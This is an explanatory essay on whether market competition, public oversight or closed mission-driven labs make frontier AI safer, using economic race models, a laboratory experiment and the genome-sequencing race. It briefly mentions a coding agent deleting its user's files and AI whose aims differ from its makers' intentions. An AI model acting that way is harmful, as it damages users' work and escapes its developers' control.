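# Do competition, public oversight or closed, mission-driven developers produce safer and more capable AI?

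## The question and the three arrangements compared

A handful of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems and largely decide how fast to develop them and how carefully to test them. People disagree about who should make these decisions. Some trust competition between firms, some want public authorities to check the developers, and others trust organisations that adopted safety as their purpose and keep their technology closed. The question covers both safety and capability, and an arrangement may well improve one while hurting the other.

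By the end of November 2026, the leading companies had taken positions. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that competition "drives progress", and also asked for shared limits on how far AI may outstrip people. Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of its rival Anthropic, asked for binding law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The two positions are closer than they appear, because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already welcomed a federal framework in September, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, though he thought the companies should start without waiting for one.

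### Three arrangements, usually mixed

Competition means that several firms sell AI to customers who can choose among them. Public oversight means that a public authority or outsiders acting under its rules inspect or test AI systems, require disclosure, or decide whether a system may go on sale.

The third arrangement, the closed, mission-driven developer, combines two separate features. A *mission-driven developer* is an organisation whose charter or ownership binds it to a purpose other than profit, such as safe AI for everyone. A *closed developer* keeps its models, methods and findings to itself and decides alone who may use or inspect them. An organisation can be one without the other, since many profit-seeking firms are closed and a charity could publish everything it learns.

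Real developers combine these arrangements. OpenAI and Anthropic are both frontier labs, companies whose models are among the most capable of their time, and both are mission-driven, largely closed and in competition with each other. *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* (Hwang and Lund, 2025) opens with Anthropic as an example of a blended form. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 as a benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. They also gave a charitable trust power over the business. If such a company behaves well, the cause may be the trust, pressure from customers or the threat of regulation.

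"Open" and "closed" also cover several things. A developer can release a model's *weights*, the trained numbers that make it work, so that anyone can run and alter it. It can publish its *research findings*, which lets rivals copy a method without getting the model. It can publish *safety evidence*, such as test results and risk analyses. Or it can give *access to inspectors*, who see material that the public does not. Amodei favours published safety methods and risk analyses, as well as embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside a company with access like an employee's. A company can do all of this without releasing its weights.

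A developer can also be open in some respects and closed in others. The Regulatory Review's *Rethinking the AI Race* points out that Meta released the weights of its Llama models but kept the training data private, and that the Llama 4 licence requires any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta's permission first. So a finding that openness helped or hurt safety means little unless we know what the developer opened and to whom.

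### What markets do well, and for whom

The best case for markets starts with invention. The economist Andrei Shleifer, in *State versus Private Ownership*, argues that owners work harder at new ideas because they keep more of what those ideas earn. An employee of a state enterprise needs permission to try something new and then shares the gain. Shleifer cites Alfred Marshall's 1907 remark that a government could print Shakespeare's works well enough but could never have got them written.

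Competition can also protect quality, because customers who dislike a product go elsewhere and firms that want future business need to maintain their reputations. OpenAI argues in its essay that competition also prevents power from becoming concentrated, and Altman warned in September that a single person or company could use very powerful AI to impose its worldview on everyone else.

In an ideal market, where buyers can judge quality and many suppliers compete at every level of it, a firm that lowers quality loses exactly as much in price as the buyer loses in value, so it does so only when it saves more than the buyer loses. This depends on the buyer being able to see the quality and being the one who suffers when it drops. Someone who pays for an AI coding assistant can tell whether the code runs, but can't easily tell whether the model would help a stranger attack a hospital's computers,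 and wouldn't bear most of the damage if it did.

### Why an owner might give up the profits

Mission-driven developers offer an answer to the problem of quality that buyers cannot see. The legal scholar Henry Hansmann, who called this problem *contract failure*, set out the answer in *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980), which Hwang and Lund summarise. Nursing-home residents, for example, are often too frail to judge their care or to move elsewhere, and an insurer may be paying, so a profit-seeking owner can skimp. The people who control a non-profit may not pocket any surplus it earns, so they gain less from skimping and families have some reason to trust them.

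*Not-for-Profit Entrepreneurs* (Glaeser and Shleifer, 2001) turned the idea into a model in which the founder may be entirely selfish. She chooses a legal form and then sells her product. Once paid, she can cut costs in ways that lower quality but that no court could verify. Buyers expect this and pay less. If she runs a non-profit, she can spend the surplus only on perks, such as nicer offices or shorter hours, which she values less than cash.

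Suppose, for example, that an AI company has one customer. A thoroughly tested model costs 60 to make and is worth 100 to that customer. After the customer pays, the founder can cut testing that the contract does not describe. Doing so saves 30 in cash, takes effort that she values at 20, and makes the model worth 40 less to the customer.

If she owns a for-profit company, she cuts the testing, because the saving of 30 outweighs the effort, which she values at 20. The customer expects this and offers only 60, so after costs of 60 she is left with 60 − 60 + 30 − 20 = 10. Suppose instead that she runs a non-profit and values perquisites at half as much as cash. The saving is then worth only 15 to her, less than the effort, so she keeps the testing. The customer gets a tested model and pays the full 100. The surplus of 40 is worth 20 to her in perquisites, twice what she would make as an owner,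 so she chooses the non-profit out of self-interest.

In the general version, effort *E* saves *K*(*E*), each further unit of effort saves less than the one before, and a dollar of perquisites is worth a fraction *d* of a dollar in cash. The for-profit founder stops cutting when *K*′(*E*) = 1, and the non-profit founder stops sooner, when *dK*′(*E*) = 1. A founder will choose the non-profit form if she gains more by committing herself to less cutting than she loses by taking her surplus in perquisites.

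The result breaks down in several ways, and most of them matter for AI.

- **Large profits.** Raise the tested model's value to the customer from 100 to 180, and the for-profit founder makes 90 while the non-profit founder gets the equivalent of 60. Glaeser and Shleifer conclude that a very profitable firm is unlikely to be a non-profit. That is awkward for anyone who counts on the form in an industry with enormous prospective earnings.
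- **Perquisites as good as cash.** If she values them at 80 per cent of cash, the saving is worth 24 to her and she cuts the testing after all. A founder who mainly wants prestige, or wants to be first with a powerful system, might be in this position, since a surplus can buy both.
- **Conversion.** The commitment holds only if she cannot later turn the non-profit into an ordinary company and collect. American hospitals have made such conversions, though the law restricts what happens to the money.
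- **Reputation.** Vlassopoulos (2009), in *Quality, Reputation and the Choice of Organizational Form*, extended the model to repeated dealings and found that where firms can sustain a reputation, founders prefer for-profit status.

The most serious failure here concerns outsiders. Suppose the lost 40 falls on strangers instead of the customer. The customer now pays 100 either way, so the for-profit founder makes 50 and the non-profit founder still gets 20. The non-profit form would still remove the founder's reason to cut the testing, but she would earn less by adopting it, so a selfish founder never would. Protecting the strangers then depends on founders who care about them. Glaeser and Shleifer allow for such founders and find that, under a technical assumption, those who care more about quality are more likely to choose the non-profit form.

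Hansmann's theory fits actual non-profits only moderately well. Hwang and Lund count 1,214 for-profit hospitals among 6,093 in the United States, which is consistent with it. But foundations also control the brewer Carlsberg and the car-parts maker Mahle, whose products buyers can judge well. Ofer Eldar's *The Organization of Social Enterprise* (2026) raises the opposite difficulty, that for-profit lenders such as BancoSol have done much to widen access to capital in developing countries without a ban on taking profits. Ira Ellman's *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations* had earlier argued that contract failure applies to donors but not to customers.

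Studies of quality don't settle the matter either. *Hospital Ownership and Quality of Care*, a review of 31 American studies, found that the apparent effect of ownership on deaths and other adverse events varied with the data source, period and region. *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) goes further and denies that non-profits are generally more trustworthy. Glaeser and Shleifer had predicted some of this difficulty, since quality that a court cannot verify is also hard for a researcher to measure. This defends the theory but also makes it hard to refute.

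A non-profit also has no shareholders to vote out its managers, and Hwang and Lund note that the state attorneys general who are supposed to supervise American non-profits generally lack the resources and incentive to do it closely. Hwang and Lund think a shared purpose can partly substitute for shareholders by giving managers a direction and staff a reason to work hard. That may be true, but only if managers and staff actually hold that purpose.

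### What a rule leaves out

Public oversight directly addresses harm to outsiders. An authority can fine a company for harming them, or withhold permission until the company has reduced the danger. A rule that binds everyone also keeps careful companies from losing customers to careless ones, which is OpenAI's stated reason for wanting shared standards. Shleifer argues that if a government could write down exactly what it wanted and enforce it, it would hardly matter whether a state agency or a private company did the work.

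Governments usually can't write contracts that fully specify quality. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) models the consequences, with prisons as its main application. A prison manager can put effort into cutting costs or improving quality, and the contract is too vague to forbid or require either. A private contractor controls the building, so he can hire cheaper guards without asking anyone. He keeps the whole saving, *c*(*e*) for effort *e*, and ignores the lost quality, *b*(*e*), which the public bears. He therefore cuts until *c*′(*e*) = 1, which is past the best point for society, where *c*′(*e*) − *b*′(*e*) = 1. To be paid for an improvement, he has to negotiate a new price with the government, and in the model he gets only half the gain, so he improves quality too little.

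A public employee needs the government's approval to cut costs or improve quality, and the government can replace him and keep part of his ideas, so he does too little of each. In this model, private provision therefore always costs less, but its quality may be better or worse. Public provision is clearly better when the damage from cost-cutting nearly cancels the saving and either improvements matter little or public employees have about as much reason to make them as contractors do.

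Shleifer later reduced the case for state provision to four conditions: private providers can save a lot by cutting quality that the contract doesn't specify, little innovation is needed, competition is weak, and reputations are weak. His example is the operation of Air Force One, the American president's plane. AI plausibly meets the first condition but plainly fails the second, so on this reasoning the state should regulate AI developers rather than build AI itself.

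But Hart and colleagues also note that any regulation is itself an incomplete contract, so the problem they describe also applies to AI companies under public rules. A company will run a test that the rules require, but it still decides whether to look for dangers the test misses. Their model also assumes that cost-cutting never does more damage than it saves, which is optimistic when the company is skipping safety work on a dangerous system. Inspectors with broad access may narrow the gap, because they can examine things the rule's writers didn't anticipate. But inspectors and the politicians above them have their own interests. Shleifer spends much of his paper on governments that use their control over firms to reward supporters or collect bribes.

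Competition is separate from ownership. Hart and colleagues point out that several state-owned firms could compete with one another and that a private firm can be a monopoly. Evidence that private firms did well therefore does not by itself show that competition was the cause.

### How to judge a case

Safety and capability should be measured separately. A developer that builds little will cause few accidents, but this doesn't show how it would handle a more powerful system. A developer can also get ahead on capability and spend some of the proceeds on safety, and a single overall score would not distinguish the gains in each.

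It is harder to work out what would have happened otherwise. Amodei explicitly makes this kind of comparison in his case for Anthropic. He believes the company can make AI less risky than it would have been if Anthropic did not exist, though he concedes that a company at the front also speeds up the whole field. Anthropic's safety record cannot settle whether he is right, because that depends on what its rivals would have done. Selection is another problem. If careful founders tend to choose mission-driven forms, as Glaeser and Shleifer's model suggests, a good record may be due entirely to the founders and not to the charter. The most informative comparisons are between cases that differ in only one feature, such as the same organisation before and after a change of ownership, or two companies with different charters under the same rules, but there are few of these.

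Rare catastrophes are the hardest risks to judge from experience. An arrangement with a 1 per cent chance of disaster each year, independent from year to year, has about a 90 per cent chance of getting through a decade without one. If the annual risk is 0.1 per cent, that chance is 99 per cent. Ten years without a disaster are therefore weak evidence of which arrangement is safer, even though one is ten times as dangerous as the other. A low count of small accidents helps only if small accidents and disasters share their causes, and a developer that alone decides what to disclose can keep the count low by not reporting accidents.

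## What economic models of an AI race predict

Catastrophes are rare and leave little experience to learn from, so much of the argument about competition in AI relies on mathematical models. These treat AI development as a game in which each developer chooses how fast to go based on what it expects its rivals to do. The main difference from an ordinary market is that the developers are in a *contest*, where whoever arrives first is more likely to win the prize. A developer therefore benefits from going faster even when the total prize is fixed, because it can take the prize from a rival.

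### The fastest team wins

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI, and later work still starts from this model. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, and picks a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI causes no disaster. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its *enmity* towards the rival, so a team with an enmity of 1 values a rival's safe victory no more than a disaster.

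Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, know this about each other, and have an enmity of 1. If the leader sets its safety level above 0.3, its speed falls below 0.6 and the other team can overtake it by dropping nearly all precautions. So the leader settles at 0.3, which leaves a 70 per cent chance of disaster. If enmity is 0.5, the leader can set its safety level at 0.6. The other team could still win by cutting its own safety level to just under 0.3, but it would gain no more than by letting the leader finish, which is worth half of 0.6 to it. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

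Adding teams raises the danger in this version because it shrinks the leading team's average lead. If *n* teams have random capabilities within a range of μ, the average gap between the best two is μ/(*n* + 1), which is a third of the range with two teams and a sixth with five.

Knowing rivals' progress also raises the risk of disaster. If neither of the two teams knows its own or its rival's capability, and μ and *e* are both 1, each chooses a safety level of 0.5. If both teams know both capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead, which averages a third, so the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent. According to *Racing to the Precipice*, these effects matter most when taking risks counts for more than skill. If the teams' capabilities differ by much more than precautions would slow them down, the leader can usually be careful and still win.

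A mission-driven developer that wants no profit can still have an enmity close to 1 if it believes a rival's AI would ruin the world. In this model, it then cuts safety as much as a developer that wants only profit. A mission makes a developer more careful in the model only if the developer also thinks its rivals would do a tolerable job.

### Racing for a prize of negative value

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. When more firms share the same pool of resources, they put more of it into speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives. Above a critical number of firms, they still race even though a firm that reaches AGI can expect to lose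 rather than gain.

Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches, that a catastrophe hits a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Suppose AGI is worth 100 to whoever gets it first, every firm loses 400 in a catastrophe, and the chance of catastrophe is 30 per cent. The expected value of reaching AGI first is 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 400, or −50. But a firm that stays out while four others race still expects to lose 120. If it joins and has a one-in-five chance of winning, it expects to lose only 106, although all five firms would be better off if nobody raced.

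*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result for firms deciding when to invest and deploy. Under some conditions, which the paper calls the "suicide region," firms rush ahead despite an expected loss. Even the risk of an existential catastrophe doesn't stop them, contrary to the usual logic of nuclear deterrence.

This depends heavily on whether a firm's own entry adds to the danger. In the example above, the fifth firm should stay out if joining would raise the chance of catastrophe from 30 per cent to anything above 33.3 per cent. If the loss from a catastrophe is 4,000 instead of 400, a rise of less than half a percentage point is enough to keep it out. So the size of the catastrophe matters to a firm that thinks its entry changes the odds. A developer that thinks it is safer than its rivals expects to lower the risk by joining, so a worse catastrophe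 gives it a stronger reason to hurry. Several developers can each believe they are safer than the others, though they can't all be right.

Bueno de Mesquita also points out that a firm may have selfish reasons to ask for a rule that binds its rivals too. OpenAI's and Amodei's requests for such rules could therefore reflect concern for the public, commercial motives, or both.

### The price of a month's delay

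Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure how much faster competing labs go than they would under a *common rule*, a limit that binds every developer. His model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its computing power among serving customers, research to make AI more capable, and safety research.

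A month's delay gives safety researchers another month to learn, but it also exposes the world to existing AI for another month. In Gan's baseline, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage by almost two thirds. The *value of a month* is the net reduction in danger when all labs slow down by a month. If safety research taught nothing, this value would be negative and there would be no safety reason to wait.

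Now let one of *N* labs think about waiting. Its delay makes only its own AI safer, which achieves one *N*th of what the industry would achieve by waiting together. Against this it loses *r*, the monthly discount on later profits, and some of its chance at the prize. That second loss is κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*, where π is the prize's share of the industry's total value and κ measures how strongly the prize depends on arriving early. Comparing the two and multiplying by *N* gives the condition for accepting the delay:

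value of a month ≥ *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

A shared rule delays everyone equally, so it changes nobody's chance of winning the prize, and the whole industry gets the safety benefit. The condition is then that the value of a month is at least *r*.

With three labs, *r* = 0.25 per cent, κ = 7.5 per cent and π = 0.5, a racing lab requires a reduction of 0.75 + 7.5 = 8.25 per cent a month, compared with 0.25 per cent under the common rule. The difference comes from the contest and from the *hazard externality*, the part of the danger created by one lab's speed that falls on others and that the lab therefore ignores. The contest is not especially fierce at this value of κ, since a lab a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other wins the prize 55 per cent of the time.

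| Arrangement in Gan's baseline | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs, prize unrelated to speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

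The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are not forecasts. Gan also assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, and then chose κ to produce that result. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be for labs to race that hard, but it isn't evidence that they do.

The results depend heavily on the starting risk. When Gan starts from a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe, the common rule reduces it to about 4 per cent, a gain of 21 percentage points instead of 69. The contest then accounts for 44 per cent of the gap, down from 65 per cent, averaged over the two orders of removing the two forces. Below a starting risk of about 12 per cent, no value of κ produces the assumed behaviour, because discounting and the hazard externality alone push labs beyond it. Median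 estimates in surveys of AI researchers, as Gan notes, are 5 to 10 per cent, although the researchers weren't asked specifically about a takeoff at full speed, which should be riskier.

The common rule in the table is also extreme. It cuts capability research to a very small share of computing power for almost six years, and progress continues only because the model assumes that computing power doubles every six months. The rule maximises the labs' joint profits, ignoring both the benefits of earlier AI to other people and the losses they would suffer if things go wrong. The version that limits the delay to at most a year is easier to imagine as a policy, but it leaves a 47 per cent risk.

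### Whether more labs make things worse

Economists disagree about the effect of extra competitors. Mattias Polborn found in *Competitive Development of Dangerous Technologies* (2025) that they reduce recklessness, but the 2026 paper on the AGI race, which he co-wrote, reached a different conclusion.

In Gan's model, too, adding labs can make each lab either more or less willing to delay, depending on how much danger an extra lab adds. The table assumes that an extra lab leaves the industry's total danger unchanged at a given research share, so each lab is responsible for a smaller part of it. If every lab instead adds a fixed amount of danger of its own, the hurdle for accepting a month's delay falls from 8.25 per cent with three labs to about 8.0 per cent with four and 7.5 per cent with five. With more labs to share the rest of the industry's value, the prize is a smaller part of it, and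 each lab is less likely to win that prize, so individual labs may slow down.

Total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one lab to five, because there are more sources of danger. A regulator who looked only at how careful each company was could miss this increase.

In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on its danger reverses at the critical number of firms. When there are few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because the firms can spend on both speed and safety. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. This would help only if the remaining firms didn't use the support to raise the stakes in other ways, such as buying political influence, which the model does not include.

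### One careful lab, or audits for all

If one developer commits to going slowly, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect its rivals to slow down too. This is partly why they see merit in a government-sponsored project that puts safety first. Gan is less hopeful. In his model, rivals respond to a small act of restraint by slowing down if the prize is large compared with what every surviving lab keeps anyway, and by speeding up if it is small. His baseline is on the boundary between the two, where rivals don't change their speed.

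Restraint by one lab does more when it is large. If one of the three labs cuts its research to the common-rule level, the other two reduce theirs from 50 to 35 per cent of computing power. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, about a quarter of the reduction achieved when the same limit binds all three. The two unrestrained labs create most of the remaining danger, and the careful lab can do little about that by restraining itself further.

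Audits have a different weakness, which is that they change nothing in the hurdle formula, so a lab still gains as much from an extra month of speed. Gan applies this to the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 that provides for controls and outside audits but sets no speed limit. If audits led every lab to raise the share of computing power it uses for safety from 5 to 25 per cent, racing labs would also raise the share for capability research from 50 to 75 per cent, taking computing power away from customers. Risk would fall from 75 to 54 per cent, compared with 4 per cent under a common rule with the same share for safety.

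A fall of 21 percentage points would still be well worth having. Gan's result applies to auditors who can only improve safety work. Auditors who could refuse permission to train or release a system until its developer had made it safe enough would, in practice, be setting a speed limit.

Another option is to make the prize smaller. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends the 2013 race model to study a clause under which firms promise in advance to share extraordinary profits. Gan doesn't discuss such clauses, but one of his checks tests a smaller prize. When the prize makes up a quarter of the industry's value instead of half, racing labs devote only 8 per cent of their computing power to capability research and the risk falls to 49 per cent, which is slightly better than the result of the fivefold increase in safety spending.

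### Whether publishing everything ends the race

Gan concludes that if every lab published every capability finding immediately, labs would slow to the pace of the common rule without anyone imposing it. They would all work from the same knowledge, so none could get ahead and they would no longer be racing. Each lab's research would also make everyone's AI arrive sooner and become more dangerous in the same proportion, so a lab couldn't get the full benefit of speed while creating only a fraction of the danger. The hurdle would therefore drop to *r*.

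Nick Bostrom had come to nearly the opposite view in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He thought that openness about safety measures and goals was probably good, but that openness about source code and science could keep laggards close behind the leader. The leader might then be unable to win the race if it used any safety method that took extra time. For example, in the 2013 model, which Bostrom co-wrote, if publication shrinks the lead from 0.3 to 0.05 and the enmity is 1, the leader's safety level falls from 0.3 to 0.05.

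Gan's ideal case and Bostrom's case differ in whether a lab can still pull ahead after publishing. In Gan's it can't, so labs gain nothing by cutting safety. In Bostrom's, the labs are close together but one still wins, and a small cut in safety may decide which. Partial openness can therefore be worse than full openness or full secrecy.

Gan lists three ways real releases fall short of his ideal. A delay between discovery and publication gives the publisher a head start. Research that stays private gives labs a reason to speed up again. And published findings reach foreign rivals, whom his model leaves out. A lab would also need a reason to keep publishing when secrecy would put it ahead, and Gan doesn't claim that labs would stay open without enforcement. Real openness therefore looks more like Bostrom's case than Gan's, at least while publication remains voluntary and selective.

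Full publication slows the race in Gan's model by removing the private reward for being first, the same reward that Shleifer's case for private ownership relies on to encourage invention. A policy that made every discovery common property at once would therefore probably hold back capability as well, by producing fewer discoveries or at least later ones. Whether that is a drawback depends on how dangerous the discoveries are.

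### When rivals can watch each other

In the models described so far, developers choose only once. Real companies can observe their rivals and change course in response, which makes restraint easier to sustain. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two profit-maximising firms would practise *pacing* without a government telling them to. Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capability so that safety work can keep up.

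Each firm can develop its AI at any speed from zero to one, while safety advances at a fixed speed *g* between zero and one. There is no danger as long as the more advanced firm's AI stays at or below the level that safety has reached. If it exceeds that level, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk rises or stays the same as the gap widens. A firm earns more as its own AI improves and less as its rival's does.

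In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms race when the danger is low. When it is high, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not, because at least one firm would do better by changing its behaviour. In between, both are equilibria, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects of the other. In this middle range, a firm that expects its rival to hold back does best by holding back too, so the race would not be a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, also disputes that common description of the AI race.

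Under the pacing strategy, a firm that is behind always races to catch up. A firm that is ahead may go a certain distance beyond the safe level, then pauses until safety or its rival catches up. Firms that are tied advance together at the rate that safety improves, and if they are slightly above the safe level, they wait for safety to catch up. Each firm holds back because breaking the strategy could set off a race that leaves both worse off.

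Whether two evenly matched firms prefer pacing together to racing together depends on how fast profits grow. Suppose racing together would raise both firms' profits by 10 per cent a year and safety advances at half the maximum speed. Pacing together would halve that growth to 5 per cent, so the firms would prefer it if racing carried an effective disaster rate above 5 per cent a year. Fudenberg and Koh assume the firms care only about their own profits. If the firms also cared about the harm to everyone else, pacing would be easier to sustain.

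Faster safety progress and more patience both help. But racing can still be an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as firms can develop AI, so two firms that distrust each other enough may race even though they would lose very little by waiting.

Secrecy makes an agreement to pace development harder to keep. In one version of the model, a firm's progress stays hidden until it deploys the result after a fixed delay. A longer delay makes cheating more tempting because the firm can build a bigger lead before its rival notices and responds. This is a particular problem with closed developers. Besides checking safety, a public inspector could report on unreleased systems, which could help companies keep an agreement that they would all prefer to keep.

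This seems to contradict the 2013 finding that more knowledge of rivals raises the danger, but the difference comes from timing. A team making a single decision can use the knowledge that a rival is close to judge how much safety to sacrifice, while a team in a long relationship with its rivals can use it to respond to cheating. *Information Hazards in AI Races* likewise treats knowledge of a rival's capability as able to affect the choice between safety and performance in several ways. Transparency is probably most useful while teams still have time to respond, and less useful near the end of the race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* similarly finds that verification slows the race during development but makes the final stage, when one firm might break out, less stable.

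### People in a laboratory race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a simple version of the race online for money. Each participant played a company with one competitor. In every round, both simultaneously chose between safe development, which moved a company one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps and paid more immediately. From the fifth round onward, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The winner received 100 units, worth £2.

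The winner could also lose everything in a setback. The chance of a setback was proportional to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, reaching 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group, if the winner had done so in every round. The main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs.

Participants chose unsafe development 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and about 56 per cent of the time when it was 60 or 90 per cent. The researchers had predicted in advance that people would be more careful at 90 per cent than at 60, but the two groups differed by only 0.03 standard deviations. The 10 per cent group, which the researchers added later, differed from the other two by about a third of a standard deviation. Participants' general appetite for risk, measured with a choice of gambles, didn't predict their behaviour.

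The rival's last move predicted participants' choices much better. Among participants who had just played safe, the odds of switching to unsafe development were about 1.9 times as high if the rival had just chosen it. For example, an increase of that size would raise a 50 per cent chance to about 65 per cent.

The title's claim about falling behind has weaker support. When both players had just played safe, each extra step of lead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of an unsafe choice. This result was barely significant in one version of the analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in another (*p* = 0.113). For participants whose own last move was unsafe, a bigger lead was instead associated with more unsafe play in the estimates. The researchers found all these patterns after their original predictions had failed, and they warn against interpreting them as causal.

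The experiment also can't show that competition itself makes people reckless, because every player had exactly one competitor. A setback hurt only the player who caused it, so the experiment didn't test how people behave when their risks endanger others. It does support the idea that people match a rival's risk-taking. A pacing agreement sustained by the threat of retaliation would require roughly that behavior.

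Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven AI models play the game and extended it to between three and five players. Unsafe play didn't rise steadily with the number of players, and the pattern varied by model. Some models could recite the rules but lost track of the state of the race or miscalculated the payoffs, so their choices are weak evidence of how companies would behave.

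### Customers and courts

Labs in Gan's model earn nothing from serving customers during the takeoff period, but real labs depend on their customers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that safety work is often hard to separate from improving quality, so fierce competition should lead companies to invest heavily in preventing many kinds of accident. For example, a coding agent that deletes its user's files is both unsafe and a bad product.

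The same analysis argues that companies neglect research into catastrophic risks, and cites reports that leading firms rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities. This fits the earlier point about quality that buyers can't see and harm to people other than the buyer. Adding customers to the race models would therefore make competition look better for everyday reliability, but would change little about the catastrophes the models mainly address. It might even speed up the race, since customers also pay for the most capable system.

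Liability could change a developer's incentives more directly. In the earlier example with five firms, joining the race made sense because a firm would lose the same amount from a catastrophe whoever caused it. Suppose the firm responsible also had to pay damages. Winning would still bring an expected gain of 70 before damages, but the winner would have a 30 per cent chance of having to pay them. If they exceeded about 233, winning would be worse than losing.

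However, a company can't pay more than it owns, and after a large enough catastrophe there might be no courts to make it pay. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* offers a partial answer. Limited and existential failures would both come from an AI whose aims differ from what its makers intended, and a developer about to deploy a system can't reliably tell which kind of failure it might cause. The prospect of paying for a limited disaster could therefore deter the developer from a deployment that might cause an existential one. This works only to the extent that the two kinds of failure share a cause, and only if the developer expects a court to be able to trace the harm to its system.

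## Rivalry and shared data in genome and protein research

The race models depend heavily on assumed numbers. Economists have been able to measure some of the same effects in two cases from biology. In sequencing the human genome, a public project that gave its data away competed with a company that sold access. In research on protein shapes, many laboratories raced to publish first, while some publicly funded groups had much less reason to hurry. Neither race threatened a catastrophe, so these cases are better evidence about speed, quality and sharing than about disasters.

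### A public project and a private rival

Sequencing a genome means working out the order of the chemical letters in an organism's DNA. The public Human Genome Project officially began in October 1990. It was expected to finish in 2005 and estimated to cost $3 billion, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Human Genome Project*.

In 1996 the heads of the project's largest laboratories met in Bermuda and agreed to post new sequences on an open website within 24 hours. American policy had previously allowed six months. Laboratories also had a financial reason to share their data. The economist Heidi Williams notes in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013) that those that broke these "Bermuda rules" could expect it to count against them when they next applied for grants.

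In May 1998 the scientist Craig Venter launched Celera, a company that planned to sequence the whole genome within three years. The public project responded by moving its completion date up to 2003. It also decided to release an early draft, although until then it had aimed for a nearly perfect sequence. The two sides jointly announced their progress at the White House in June 2000 and published drafts in February 2001. Celera stopped sequencing then, with its draft still incomplete. The public project carried on and declared its sequence complete in April 2003.

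Many observers thought Celera's arrival sped up the public project, and the timing supports them. The project finished about two years ahead of its original date, but better sequencing machines might have brought the date forward even without competition. The early draft is stronger evidence of Celera's influence, because it changed what the project produced as well as its schedule.

The public project had no profits to protect, but its mission gave it a reason to hurry. According to the legal scholar Rebecca Eisenberg, one purpose of the Bermuda rules was to discourage companies from patenting genes. The project therefore cared who won, much like a team in the 2013 race model that dislikes the idea of its rival winning.

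Celera's own contribution is harder to judge. Three leaders of the public project, Robert Waterston, Eric Lander and John Sulston, argued in *On the Sequencing of the Human Genome* (2002) that Celera's draft wasn't an independent achievement, because the company had combined the public sequence with its own. Celera's scientists replied that they had first cut the public sequence into short fragments, so their method still had to assemble the genome. Both sides accepted that Celera had used the public data, but they disagreed about how much it had helped.

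Comparing Celera's three years with the public project's thirteen is misleading because Celera could download the public project's results as they appeared. Celera's terms, however, kept its own data out of public databases. A developer that publishes everything can therefore help a closed rival, and a closed company's rapid progress may partly reflect work that others shared.

### What Celera's restrictions cost

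Celera protected its data by contract. Anyone could look at the sequence on its website or order a free DVD after agreeing not to sell or redistribute the data. Academics could use it for non-commercial research, but companies had to pay substantial fees for the data and negotiate a licence for any product they developed from it. Celera's rights over a gene ended when the public project sequenced it, and everyone knew this would happen by 2003.

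In principle, these rights needn't have blocked anything useful. If Pfizer had found a way to turn a Celera gene into a diagnostic test, the two companies could have agreed on a licence that left both better off. But negotiations take time and sometimes fail, and then the test may never be developed.

To find out whether this happened, Williams traced later work on 27,882 human genes. She compared the 1,682 genes that Celera had once held rights over, about 6 per cent of the total, with other genes sequenced in the same year. By 2009, scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers linking each Celera gene to a disease or other trait, compared with 2.1 for the others. Laboratories offered diagnostic tests using 3 per cent of the Celera genes and 5.4 per cent of the others.

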